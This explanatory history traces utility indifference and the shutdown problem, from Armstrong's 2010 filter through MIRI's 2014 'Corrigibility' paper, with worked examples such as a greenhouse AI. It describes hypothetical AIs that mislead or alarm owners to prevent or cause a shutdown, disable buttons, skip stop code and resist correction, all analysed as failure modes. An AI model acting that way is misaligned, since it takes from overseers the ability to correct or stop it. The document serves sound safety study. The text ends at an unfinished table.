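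Armstrong did accept the commenter's other worry, that the mechanism might become too dangerous to use. Once the AI was running half the phones and cars in the country, people would have to either overlook its minor defections or switch off technology that society depends on. The AI would not prepare for being switched off, because it plans as though the mechanism will fail. The commenter concluded that such an AI must not control an unstable nuclear reactor, and Armstrong agreed. When another reader complained that the AI might be flying aircraft when the explosives went off, Armstrong replied that this was still better than letting it take over.

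### Would an indifferent AI kill itself?

Readers repeatedly objected that an AI indifferent to its own destruction would get itself destroyed, since dying is easier than working. Armstrong gave his clearest answers in 2012, in the comments under an essay by Yudkowsky. One critic there supposed that destruction would always be worth as much as the AI's best alternative, and imagined an AI called Papey that wants paperclips. Papey can make 1,000 paperclips and provoke its operators into killing it, or make 999, stay alive and expect to make 2 more. The critic scored both options at 1,001 and had Papey break ties at random. Papey would then have a better than 99% chance of getting itself killed within seven decisions.

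Armstrong pointed out that the filter compares a successful explosion with a failed one after the same behaviour. If Papey had made 1,000 paperclips when the operators pressed the button, and the explosives failed, Papey could go on to make perhaps 2 more.

| Papey's plan | Expected paperclips, as the filter counts them |
|---|---|
| Misbehave and leave the explosives alone | 1,002 |
| Pretend to behave | 999 + 2 = 1,001 |
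| Disarm the explosives, with a 50% chance of losing one paperclip, then misbehave | 1,001.5 |

Papey misbehaves in full view of its operators, who can blow it up. Armstrong granted that if Papey lost nothing by disarming the explosives, whether it disarmed them would depend on how it breaks ties.

The critic tried again with an AI that gets 10 units for curing cancer. It has an 80% chance of finding the cure if it works on it, and a 90% chance of frightening people into blowing it up if it acts like a mad machine. If destruction were always worth 10 units, provoking people would score 9 and working on the cure only 8. But the filter gives a destroyed AI 10 units only in the worlds where it would have found the cure, which averages to 8. Provoking people therefore also scores 8, so the AI gains nothing by it.

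Armstrong explained that this result assumes the chance that the AI could find a cure doesn't depend on whether the explosives work or on whether people decide to set them off. The critic accepted the answer and restated it well, saying that the AI is indifferent to whether an attempt to kill it succeeds, but not to suicide as such.

### An AI that only answers questions

Armstrong told the same critic that he wasn't recommending indifference to death in this case and would rather make an AI indifferent to whether anyone reads its output. This suggestion was relevant to the dispute that Yudkowsky's essay addressed. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting "tool AI", software that, like Google Maps, displays information and suggestions but leaves people to act on them. Yudkowsky replied that a machine that only gives advice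 could still be dangerous.

In one of the essay's examples, adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. An AI that chooses its answers by their effects would rate this answer highly because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The effect of Armstrong's arrangement can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the AI gets 50 units if the disease goes away for free, 20 if it goes away after an expensive treatment, and another 10 if an automatic check finds its answer accurate. The AI lies because lying scores 50, while honestly recommending the treatment scores only 30.

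Now suppose the random erasure described earlier comes after the check, so the AI values each answer as though the patient will never read it. What would happen to the patient without advice is the same for both answers, so it doesn't affect the choice. Beyond that, honesty scores 10 and the lie scores 0. The AI therefore tells the truth, and the patient almost always gets to read it.

The question-answering AI also gives Armstrong his best reason for changing utilities instead of beliefs. With an altered prior, the AI in the detonator example would see the event it believed impossible only if it survived the signal. A question-answering AI with an altered prior would be certain that nobody could ever read its answers, but would then find people reading nearly all of them.

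Without the reward for accuracy, both answers in the example would score the same, and the AI would have no reason to prefer the truth. Indifference can remove the incentive to manipulate the reader, but the designers would still need to reward good answers in a way that doesn't depend on anybody reading them.

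## How the idea reached MIRI's research programme, 2012 to 2014

In 2012 Armstrong was still explaining his filter in the comments under one of Yudkowsky's essays. Within about two years, he had written a paper on it with Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers, and MIRI had adopted utility indifference as a research problem. Documents from those years show which of the four authors met and when, but not who suggested working on the filter at MIRI, or who adapted it from a way to blow up an AI into a way to change an AI's goals.

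### Seven workshops

Between November 2012 and May 2014, MIRI held seven research workshops, each one to three weeks long. MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists who attended and summarises what they worked on.

| Workshop | Later authors of "Corrigibility" present | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | Yudkowsky | Löbian obstacle |
| April 2013, Berkeley | Armstrong, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky | Löbian obstacle, cooperation between programs |
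| July 2013, Berkeley | Fallenstein, Yudkowsky | Löbian obstacle, probabilities for logical statements |
| September 2013, Berkeley | Yudkowsky | Decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | Armstrong, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky | Reflective agents, probabilistic logic |
| December 2013, Berkeley | Fallenstein, Soares, Yudkowsky | Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic |
| May 2014, Berkeley | Fallenstein, Soares, Yudkowsky | "A variety of problems related to Friendly AI" |

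The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent that relies on formal proof tries to prove that a smarter successor reasons soundly. A sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the agent has trouble proving this about a successor that uses the same kind of system. MIRI was therefore already studying agents that build other agents, which Armstrong's report had only warned about.

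None of the seven summaries mentions corrigibility, shutdown or indifference. Armstrong spent a total of up to four weeks at workshops with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, so he had time to discuss the filter with them, but there is no record that he did. He and Soares never appear on the same list.

The work most likely began at the May 2014 workshop, though this is a guess from dates and names. All three of the paper's MIRI authors were there, the summary is vague enough to cover it, and MIRI lists no further workshop until May 2015. The other participants were Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire, Nisan Stiennon and Qiaochu Yuan. MIRI's release notice *New report* (2014) dates the workshop's first technical report to 30 May and mentions others in progress, without giving their subjects.

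### The "Loudness" report

That first report, *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon 2014), deals with a problem closely related to shutdown. It considers an AI that is unsure which preferences it should follow. The obvious method is to write a utility function for each possibility and maximise their probability-weighted average. But doubling a utility function doubles its influence on the average without changing the preferences it represents.

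One of their examples is an AI that is uncertain whether to make paperclips or staples. Suppose it gives paperclips a probability of 0.6 and staples 0.4, it can make only one, and the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Paperclips then score 0.6 and staples 0.4, so it makes paperclips. If a programmer doubles the utility function for staples, staples score 0.8 and the AI makes staples, although it still gives paperclips the higher probability of being right.

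Fallenstein and Stiennon combine the two numbers into one. They stretch or shrink each utility function to run from 0 to 1, and write $s_m$ for the width of the original function's range under hypothesis $m$. The "loudness" of that hypothesis is

$$L(m) = \frac{P(m)\,s_m}{\sum_{k} P(k)\,s_k}.$$

After the doubling, paperclips have a loudness of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, and staples have about 0.57. The AI's choices depend only on these numbers. Designers can't use the formula to work out what the loudness should be, and Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that there is always a fact about how strong one set of preferences is compared with another.

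Fallenstein and Stiennon's model assumes that the AI's actions can't affect which preferences are correct. Under that assumption, adding a constant to one of the utility functions doesn't change how the AI ranks its plans. If the staple hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, adding 1,000 to every staple outcome adds 400 to every plan. A shutdown button breaks the assumption, because the AI can influence whether someone presses it. If the AI could raise the probability of the staple hypothesis from 0.4 to 0.5, it would gain 100 units of expected utility from the added constant alone. Designers who combine a function for normal work with one for shutting down therefore have to get the constant right as well as the scale, and a correction term supplies such a constant. Fallenstein and Stiennon do not draw this connection themselves.

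### Who suggested the word "corrigibility"

The name also dates from May 2014. Yudkowsky had asked on Facebook for help naming the concept, and Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos about AI safety, proposed "Corrigible Reasoning". He gave the dictionary definition of corrigible, "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed", and added that AIs that failed the test would be incorrigible.

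Yudkowsky later remembered coining the term "corrigibility" himself, possibly at a MIRI workshop. When someone found the Facebook comment, he agreed that Miles had invented the word, but wanted people to distinguish naming a concept from inventing it. Paul Christiano, who attended five of the seven workshops, likewise credits Yudkowsky with the concept and Miles with the name in his post on corrigibility.

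"Corrigibility" covers more than utility indifference, and Armstrong at first used the word more narrowly than MIRI did. In a later post, *Double corrigibility*, he used it for the technique of compensating an AI for a change of values. A commenter from MIRI objected that this technique was utility indifference, and that corrigibility was the "broad vague problem" the technique was meant to solve. The commenter compared this to the difference between "managing uncertainty" and any particular method of doing so, such as fuzzy logic or probability theory. Armstrong replied that he should probably adopt MIRI's usage because it was more common.

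Armstrong proposed a solution in 2010, four years before the problem had a name. In its October 2014 release notice, MIRI called corrigibility a new problem area in Friendly AI research.

### The technical agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's report 2014-8. They ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. The surviving text of the report cites papers from 2015, so MIRI must have revised it after numbering it.

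Corrigibility comes under the last of these, in a short section on "error-tolerant" designs. It was a small part of the programme. Of the fourteen technical problems that Soares and Fallenstein list, eight concern reliable reasoning, including the Löbian obstacle, and only three concern error tolerance. But they want people to work on error tolerance early because they expect researchers eventually to hand much of their work over to AI. An AI with incentives to deceive its programmers can't safely take on any safety research, least of all research on error tolerance.

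"Corrigibility" defines the problem as finding a kind of reasoning that reflects that an agent is "incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways". Uncertainty about preferences, the subject of the "Loudness" report, does not produce this kind of reasoning. An AI unsure of its goals might well stop to ask people questions. But if its programmers had made a mistake in the rules by which it learns from the answers, it would still resist their attempts to change those rules.

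Soares and Fallenstein had no general theory, so they describe the active research as work on toy problems. One of these is the shutdown problem, for which they call Armstrong's technique a partial solution but "not a fully satisfactory one". They also give utility indifference its own entry, where the goal is to find a utility function under which agents switch their preferences on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch.

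They refer the reader to Armstrong's forthcoming workshop paper for discussion of this entry, and their bibliography omits his 2010 report. Soares and colleagues also cite the workshop paper when they introduce the technique. Unlike the 2010 report, that paper, *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015), discusses agents that acquire new values while running and may manipulate the process because of the values they already have. By the time MIRI cited him, Armstrong had moved from explosives to changes of goal. This may be how the technique gained a second utility function, although no document confirms it.

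*Forum digest* (March 2015), a guide to posts on MIRI's research forum, recommends the 2010 report as an older paper that explains the approach.

### Arbital's credit to Armstrong

The fullest acknowledgement of the 2010 report came later, on Arbital, a reference site where MIRI's researchers explained their field. Arbital's article on utility indifference describes the report's proposal as the first for solving the shutdown problem, and the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. According to the article, Armstrong invented the problem of utility indifference "but did not solve it successfully".

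The article then presents a formula as the report's solution. It uses two utility functions, $U_X$ for normal behaviour and $U_Y$ for suspending operation:

$$U_2 = \begin{cases} U_X & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_Y + \theta & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases} \qquad \theta = \max_a E[U_X \mid a] - \max_a E[U_Y \mid a].$$

If the best plan for normal work is worth 100 and the best plan for suspending is worth 5, then $\theta$ is 95, and the AI expects 100 either way.

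Arbital's formula is not in Armstrong's report. Armstrong adjusts a single utility function, $u$, and has no separate one for suspending operation, because his AI is supposed to have been destroyed by then. His correction also compares average utilities within one history, while Arbital's compares the best plans available overall. His filter is not a special case of Arbital's formula either, because if $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are both set to $u$, the two maxima are equal, $\theta$ is zero, and the AI keeps its original reasons to interfere with the button. Arbital's formula also omits the random event $X$, on which Armstrong's proofs depend.

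Arbital's verdict on Armstrong's proposal is fairer than the formula it gives for it. The article requires an AI to preserve its switch even when it can rewrite itself, and Armstrong had proved only that the adjusted AI is indifferent to $X$, not that it would remain indifferent. The article also rejects the two-function formula because Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argued that such an AI would not keep its shutdown function. That formula isn't Armstrong's, so whether their argument also defeats his version has to be examined separately.

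### What MIRI's researchers remembered in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares described MIRI's motives in 2025, in the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall choosing the problem partly because it seemed relatively easy to explain to outside researchers, whom they hoped to recruit to work on it. A post titled *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the relevant passages.

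MIRI had wanted outsiders' attention for some time. In an October 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker for the institute said that technical research attracted very able people more easily than strategy work did, and that academics received it better. The institute hoped that people who came for the mathematics would also start thinking about the wider strategic questions.

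Yudkowsky and Soares explain the problem to outsiders using an AI with a button that swaps one utility function for another. An imaginary computer scientist keeps proposing fixes. The scientist first suggests a few lines of code that make the swap, but the AI would delete them. The scientist then suggests a combined utility function that counts the first set of goals until someone presses the button and the second set afterwards. The AI would keep this code, but it would try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which goals were easier to satisfy.

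The computer scientist then suggests scaling the two functions so that the AI expects the same utility from each. That works only until the AI's prospects change. Suppose normal work and shutdown are each worth 100 when the designers set the scale, and then a fire destroys the AI's laboratory and normal work falls to 60. Shutdown is now worth 40 more, so the AI tries to get the button pressed. Armstrong had met a similar problem in 2010, which is why he gave each history its own correction. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the computer scientist's next idea, which they don't spell out, because, they say, it amounts to an AI believing that nobody can ever press the button.

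Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI ran "some workshops" on the problem with various mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. They don't name or date these workshops, so it is unclear whether the one in May 2014 was among them. The lack of a good idea is weak evidence that the problem has no solution, since by their own account the effort came nowhere near what physicists have put into string theory. They still treat the failures as a sign that correctable AI will be hard to build.

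The plan to interest outsiders seems to have gone badly too. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that it was hard to make grantmakers and journal editors understand the problem. Many saw a simple mathematical puzzle and concluded that MIRI expected real AI to be simple and mathematical. They missed the underlying point that an AI's ability to steer towards its goals is hard to damage, just as its probabilities are.

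Yudkowsky and Soares now somewhat regret framing the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. That framing made clear why anyone would want a shutdown button, but they were interested in how an AI could take in one more yes-or-no answer from people about what it should value. They wish they had called the problem something like "the preference-learning problem". An AI that learns its preferences from people might remove the machinery that lets them adjust those preferences, or manipulate them into asking for something easy. It might also predict where the learning process would end up, adopt that result at once, and ignore anyone who said the process itself contained a mistake.

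The older documents support this part of the account, which was given in hindsight. The agenda's entry on utility indifference discusses switching preferences and doesn't mention shutdown, and Arbital's article calls the switch a very simple case of learning values from observation. In the 2014 paper, Soares and colleagues wrote that they didn't expect anyone to use these techniques to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents.

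## The Corrigibility paper: the shutdown problem and indifference restated

Armstrong's 2010 report was about blowing up an AI that had turned against its makers. In "Corrigibility", Soares and colleagues set the harder goal of a powerful AI that has no incentive to resist when its programmers correct its goals, and that would ideally help them do it. They list the minimum requirements for corrigibility.

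- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

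An AI with Armstrong's filter would meet few of the paper's requirements for corrigibility, since it may deceive people and has no reason to maintain the detonator. Soares and colleagues write that failing to achieve corrigibility "seems like sufficient reason to give up" on a project or method.

The definition is hard to test as it stands. As Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control*, it is partly about intentions, because it forbids the agent to attempt certain things, and a direct formal version would probably need a theory of intent. The mathematical part of the 2014 paper deals with incentives instead. An agent's utility function gives it an incentive to choose one action over another if the first has higher expected utility, and anyone with the function and the probabilities can check this.

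### Why not penalties or uncertainty?

Soares and colleagues reject two simpler remedies. The first is to penalise behaviour such as deception or blocking the button, but this only leads the agent to search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which no sensible designer would do.

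Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes an agent that has to reach a target on a small grid of tiles. On the way, it must cross a tile that sometimes sends it a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the agent walks to the target and refuses any request. If the designers penalise refusal, it detours to press the button. If they reward acceptance instead, it triggers requests on purpose. Hudson grants that the designers could simply penalise the detour too in this small example. They could not do so if there were too many ways of blocking a signal to list, or if the agent noticed one they had missed.

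The other remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it has something to learn from people. Soares and colleagues reply with a deliberately crude example, in which an agent is built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and its programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain and will study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will resist being turned off because it could no longer give people the drugs.

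Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a more hopeful view in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their AI accounts for the possibility that its estimate of utility is wrong, and they argue that this gives it a natural incentive to be corrigible. If somebody who knows better tries to switch it off, the AI can infer that its plan was probably bad.

This depends on the AI drawing the right conclusion. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games in which the programmers may have made a mistake in the reward function. In one of them, a risky action either gains the person 2 units or loses them 50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants, and the AI doesn't know which. One time in ten, the AI also has a sign error in its code and counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever it learns about the person, and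 ignores an instruction to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 units in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 units per game, which is more than the 2 units they can gain at best.

Hard-coding the AI to obey the shutdown instruction fixes the problem in the game, and the person can then average 0.9. But when Carey adds a path that avoids the states where people can give the instruction, the faulty AI takes that path.

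Carey put the sign error in by hand, so these games show what could go wrong, not how often it would. Still, people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has already failed. Carey would prefer a guarantee that holds as long as one small, verified piece of code is right, even if the programmers made mistakes everywhere else. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that even a correctly programmed AI has a better option than deferring to people who know its goal better than it does, which is to learn the goal by observing them. After that, it has no more reason to defer.

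### A model with three steps

Soares and colleagues call shutdown a brute form of correction and reduce it to three steps. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from an observation, $o$. The agent then takes a second action, $a_2$. Press is the set of observations that show somebody pressed the button.

Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse and measures utility in tonnes of tomatoes. In the morning, it can either only tend the plants or also do something that affects whether its owners press the shutdown button. The owners decide at noon, and in the afternoon the AI either keeps working or shuts down.

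Nalisnick's *The Off-Switch Problem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, describes the third step as an extra one in which the agent must agree to shut down. Ordinary machines don't have this step, because the switch cuts the power whatever the machine is doing.

The agent plans backwards. It works out its best second action for each possible observation, then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given how it will behave later:

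$$A_2(a_1, o) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_2} U(a_1, o, a_2), \qquad A_1 = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_1} \sum_{o} p(o\,; a_1)\, U\big(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o)\big).$$

Here "argmax" means the option that makes the expression largest, and $p(o\,; a_1)$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after taking $a_1$. The first action therefore affects the chance that somebody presses the button.

The designers start with two utility functions. $U_N$, for normal operation, is their first attempt to write down what they want. It may be wrong, which is why they want a shutdown button. $U_S$ rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assume that the designers have such a function, and admit that this is unrealistic. An AI on a single computer could shut down by saving its state to disk and turning off the power. But an AI that has started constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it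 stopped all its machinery at once, while taking the building down again would keep parts of the AI running for hours or days.

The shutdown problem is to combine $U_N$ and $U_S$ into one utility function, $U$, that meets five requirements, or "desiderata".

1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
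3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

These requirements are narrower than the definition of corrigibility. They don't require the agent to repair a broken shutdown button, for instance. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, makes the same distinction and explains that usefulness belongs on the list because, if nobody can build an agent that is both useful and easy to shut down, developers may settle for one that is only useful.

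### Rewards that are too small or too large

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. For their first two theorems, Soares and colleagues give $U_S$ the simplest possible form, in which it equals $c_{\text{high}}$ if the agent shuts down after a press and a smaller value, $c_{\text{low}}$, otherwise. The choice of these two values doesn't change the preference $U_S$ expresses on its own, but the size of $c_{\text{high}}$ matters a great deal when $U_S$ is combined with $U_N$.

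Suppose that a normal day in the greenhouse is worth 10 and that the owners press the button with probability 0.5 if the AI leaves the matter alone. It could spend part of the morning writing a misleading report, which would cost 1 tonne and cut the probability to 0.1. Or it could alarm the owners by flooding a few beds, which would also cost 1 tonne but would raise the probability to 0.9. Writing $c$ for $c_{\text{high}}$, the options score

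$$\begin{aligned}
\text{leave the button alone: } & 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c,\\
\text{mislead the owners: } & 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c,\\
\text{alarm the owners: } & 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.
\end{aligned}$$

| Reward for shutting down | Leave alone | Mislead | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

The agent prefers misleading its owners to leaving them alone when $c$ is below 7.75, and it prefers alarming them to leaving them alone when $c$ is above 10.25. Theorem 1 generalizes the first result. If an action lowers the agent's utility under $U_N$ but makes a button press less likely, the agent will still prefer it to leaving the button alone when the reward for shutting down is low enough. Theorem 2 generalizes the second result to any such action that makes a press more likely, when the reward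 is high enough.

The proof of Theorem 1 supplies a formula for its threshold:

$$\zeta = v_N(a_1^-) - \frac{p(\text{not Press}\,; a_1^*)\cdot\chi}{\delta} = 9 - \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.4} = 7.75.$$

Here $a_1^-$ is the manipulative action and $a_1^*$ is leaving the button alone. $v_N$ is the value of normal operation after an action, $\chi$ is the loss from manipulating, and $\delta$ is the resulting change in probability. If the AI makes the misleading report, it loses 1 tonne in the half of cases where the owners would have left the button alone anyway, or 0.5 on average, but its probability of getting 9 instead of $c$ rises by 0.4. The calculation for alarming the owners is the same with the sign reversed, and gives 9 + 1.25 = 10.25.

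Soares and colleagues distinguish manipulation from meeting the conditions of Theorem 1. An agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, and this might reassure the programmers so that they don't press the button. That would meet the conditions without being manipulative. Some manipulative actions also fall outside the conditions. The theorems show only that a badly chosen reward will encourage the agent to go to extra trouble to manipulate the programmers whenever it has the opportunity.

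An excessive reward is the more alarming mistake. An agent that wants the button pressed but can't reach it might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

With these numbers, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. This range exists only because manipulation makes the AI lose tonnes. If the misleading report and the flood each lost it only 0.1 tonnes, the range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the loss approaches zero, the only safe reward left is 10, which is what the AI could get from a normal day. Soares and colleagues suggest setting $c_{\text{high}}$ to this value, the most the AI can get under $U_N$ when nobody presses the button.

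### Why a fixed reward goes wrong

The designers may not know the right reward when they build the agent, and even if they do, it won't stay right. Suppose they choose 10 for the greenhouse. If a warm spring then raises the value of a normal day to 14, the safe range rises to between 11.75 and 14.25, so the reward is too small and the AI misleads the owners. If a frost instead cuts the value of a normal day to 4, the safe range falls to between 1.75 and 4.25, so the reward is too large and the AI starts flooding beds. Soares and colleagues illustrate this problem with an agent that wins the lottery and so gains a reason to prevent its shutdown.

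Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows in a simulation how exact the balance may have to be. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It earns 2 units for every petrol car until the public presses a button to stop their production, after which it loses 2 units for each one. An electric car normally earns 1 unit both before and after the press. The agent can divert a tenth of its output into lobbying for the public to press the button earlier or later. Holtman tried seven values, from 0.5 to 3.5, for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press at every value below 2 and for an earlier one at every value above 2. It did not lobby at 2, the value of a petrol car before the press.

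The designers would have to build that figure in before starting the agent. If people instead chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about it. Holtman credits Armstrong's 2015 paper with the insight that the designers can program the agent to calculate the figure, so nobody has to work it out beforehand.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues now drop the simple form of $U_S$. It may depend on the first action as well as the last, so that it can mark an agent down for having built a machine that nobody can turn off. They define the combined function, using what they call a variation on Armstrong's technique, as

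$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if } o \text{ is not in Press},\\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if } o \text{ is in Press.}\end{cases}$$

The correction term, $f(a_1)$, has to make the two cases equally good in expectation after every possible first action:

$$E[U_N \mid \text{not Press}\,; a_1] = E[U_S + f(a_1) \mid \text{Press}\,; a_1].$$

Once the agent has taken its first action, $f(a_1)$ is just a number, so it can come out of the expectation on the right. Rearranging gives

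$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not Press}\,; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{Press}\,; a_1].$$

The first part adds the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from $U_S$, which removes any incentive to cause a press.

Let $U_S$ be worth 3 if the greenhouse AI shuts down and 0 if it carries on. If the AI leaves the button alone, $f$ is 10 − 3 = 7. If it misleads or alarms the owners, a normal day is worth only 9, so $f$ is 6. The scores are now

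$$\begin{aligned}
\text{leave the button alone: } & 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (3 + 7) = 10,\\
\text{mislead the owners: } & 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times (3 + 6) = 9,\\
\text{alarm the owners: } & 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times (3 + 6) = 9.
\end{aligned}$$

Both kinds of manipulation lose the AI a tonne and gain it nothing. After the warm spring, the correction for leaving the button alone rises to 11, and the scores are 14, 13 and 13. After the frost, it falls to 1, and they are 4, 3 and 3. The designers don't have to change anything, nor do they need to worry about the scale of $U_S$ any more. If they had written 300 for shutting down instead of 3, the correction on a normal day would be −290, and the AI would behave the same.

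The agent can calculate $f$ even though the definition looks circular. The calculation requires the agent to predict its second action, which maximises $U$, and $U$ contains $f$. But by the time the agent chooses that action, the first is in the past, so $f(a_1)$ adds the same amount to every remaining option. In the greenhouse, adding 7 turns a choice between 3 and 0 into a choice between 10 and 7, and the AI shuts down either way. The agent can therefore find its best action after a press from $U_S$ alone and its best action without a press from $U_N$ alone, then calculate the two expectations and subtract.

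Real agents act more than three times, and Soares and colleagues note that $f$ then needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history. Armstrong's filter similarly gave each history its own correction.

### What the agent does

Theorem 3 follows directly from the argument about circularity. An agent that observes a press chooses its second action as an agent with $U_S$ alone would, so it shuts down. In the slides, Nalisnick stresses that "indifference" describes only the first decision. Before noon, the greenhouse AI is indifferent to whether the owners will press the button. Once they have pressed it, the AI prefers to shut down, because shutting down is worth 3 more than carrying on.

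Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Let $q$ be the probability of a press after $a_1$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
E[U\,; a_1] &= (1-q)\, E[U_N \mid \text{not Press}\,; a_1] + q\,\big(E[U_S \mid \text{Press}\,; a_1] + f(a_1)\big)\\
&= E[U_N \mid \text{not Press}\,; a_1].
\end{aligned}$$

The bracket equals $E[U_N \mid \text{not Press}\,; a_1]$ by the definition of $f$, so the two weights add up to one and $q$ disappears. The agent therefore prefers whichever first action has the higher value under $U_N$ given that nobody presses the button. It won't accept any loss under $U_N$, however small, just to change the probability of a press.

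The theorem does not rule out manipulation that leaves the AI's score unchanged. If the misleading report did not reduce the number of tomatoes, it would score 10, the same as leaving the owners alone, and the AI would have no reason to prefer either. The AI would prefer an action that disabled the button and produced a few extra tomatoes. Carey found the same weakness in a game with a simple version of indifference. When avoiding the button slightly lowered its score, the faulty AI let people shut it down, but when it could reuse the button's parts for a slight gain, it avoided the button and went on to cause the disaster.

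The algebra also works only if the button could be pressed or left unpressed. If the AI could fit a perfect lock to the button, the expectation given a press would be an average over no cases, so $f$ would be undefined. Carey and Everitt state this condition in their analysis of indifference, requiring every instruction to have nonzero probability whatever the agent does. The same problem was one of Armstrong's reasons for using a quantum device in 2010.

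Theorem 5 combines these results. In choosing its first action, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises $U_N$ and believes that nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it goes on maximising $U_N$. Its actual beliefs stay accurate, so the greenhouse AI can put the chance of a press at 50% and still plan its morning as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

This seems to satisfy the requirement to maximise $U_N$ "otherwise". It also means that the agent does not prepare for shutdown, and the paper uses Theorem 6 to make this one of its two objections to its own construction.

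### What had changed since 2010

The new correction has the same form as Armstrong's, except that he took both averages from a single utility function, while Soares and colleagues take one from $U_N$ and the other from $U_S$.

The agent needs the second function because it now has to shut itself down, whereas Armstrong relied on explosives. The greenhouse AI wants to shut down after the button is pressed, which helps people who can't count on overpowering it. But its designers have to define shutting down, while Armstrong's had to define only one random event. The safeguard also now depends on the AI's own code, so it matters much more what happens to that code when the AI rewrites itself.

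The remaining change is in the event itself. Armstrong's $X$ took place inside a sealed device with fixed odds, whereas the greenhouse owners press a button for their own reasons, and what the AI does in the morning can influence them. Theorem 4 still holds when the odds change, since $q$ cancels whatever its value. But in the 2010 setup the two sets of worlds had identical histories up to the random event, so the AI could learn nothing else from a blocked signal. Days without a button press may differ from other days in many ways. If the owners tend to press the button when the crop looks poor, the days without a press are mostly good ones, and the bonus gives the AI the utility of a good day even when it has had a bad one. The paper's other objection, which involves a coin toss, starts from this difference.

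## The Corrigibility paper's two objections to indifference

Soares and colleagues reject their own formula for two reasons. An agent that maximises it will give up nothing to keep its ability to shut down, and it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Both faults follow from Theorem 4, under which the agent ranks its first actions only by how well each does under $U_N$ in the cases where nobody presses the button.

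### Machinery that ignores the button

The paper illustrates the loss of shutdown behaviour with a construction project. An agent is about to start building with heavy machinery, and it will write the software that controls the machines. It could program them to stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but it is unwilling to use the little time and computing power this would take.

Since $U_S$ can depend on the agent's first action, designers who foresaw this problem could add a severe penalty to $U_S$ for cases where somebody presses the button and the machines keep running. Soares and colleagues show that the penalty makes no difference.

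Let $v_N$ be the value of an action under $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and $v_S$ its value under $U_S$ if somebody does:

$$v_N(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not Press}\,; a_1], \qquad v_S(a_1) = E[U_S \mid \text{Press}\,; a_1].$$

The correction term is then $f(a_1) = v_N(a_1) - v_S(a_1)$. Suppose the finished building is worth 100 under $U_N$, and skipping the stop code saves a few minutes, worth 0.01. Under $U_S$, a clean shutdown is worth 0, and leaving the machines running after the button is pressed is worth −1,000.

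| | Write the stop code | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
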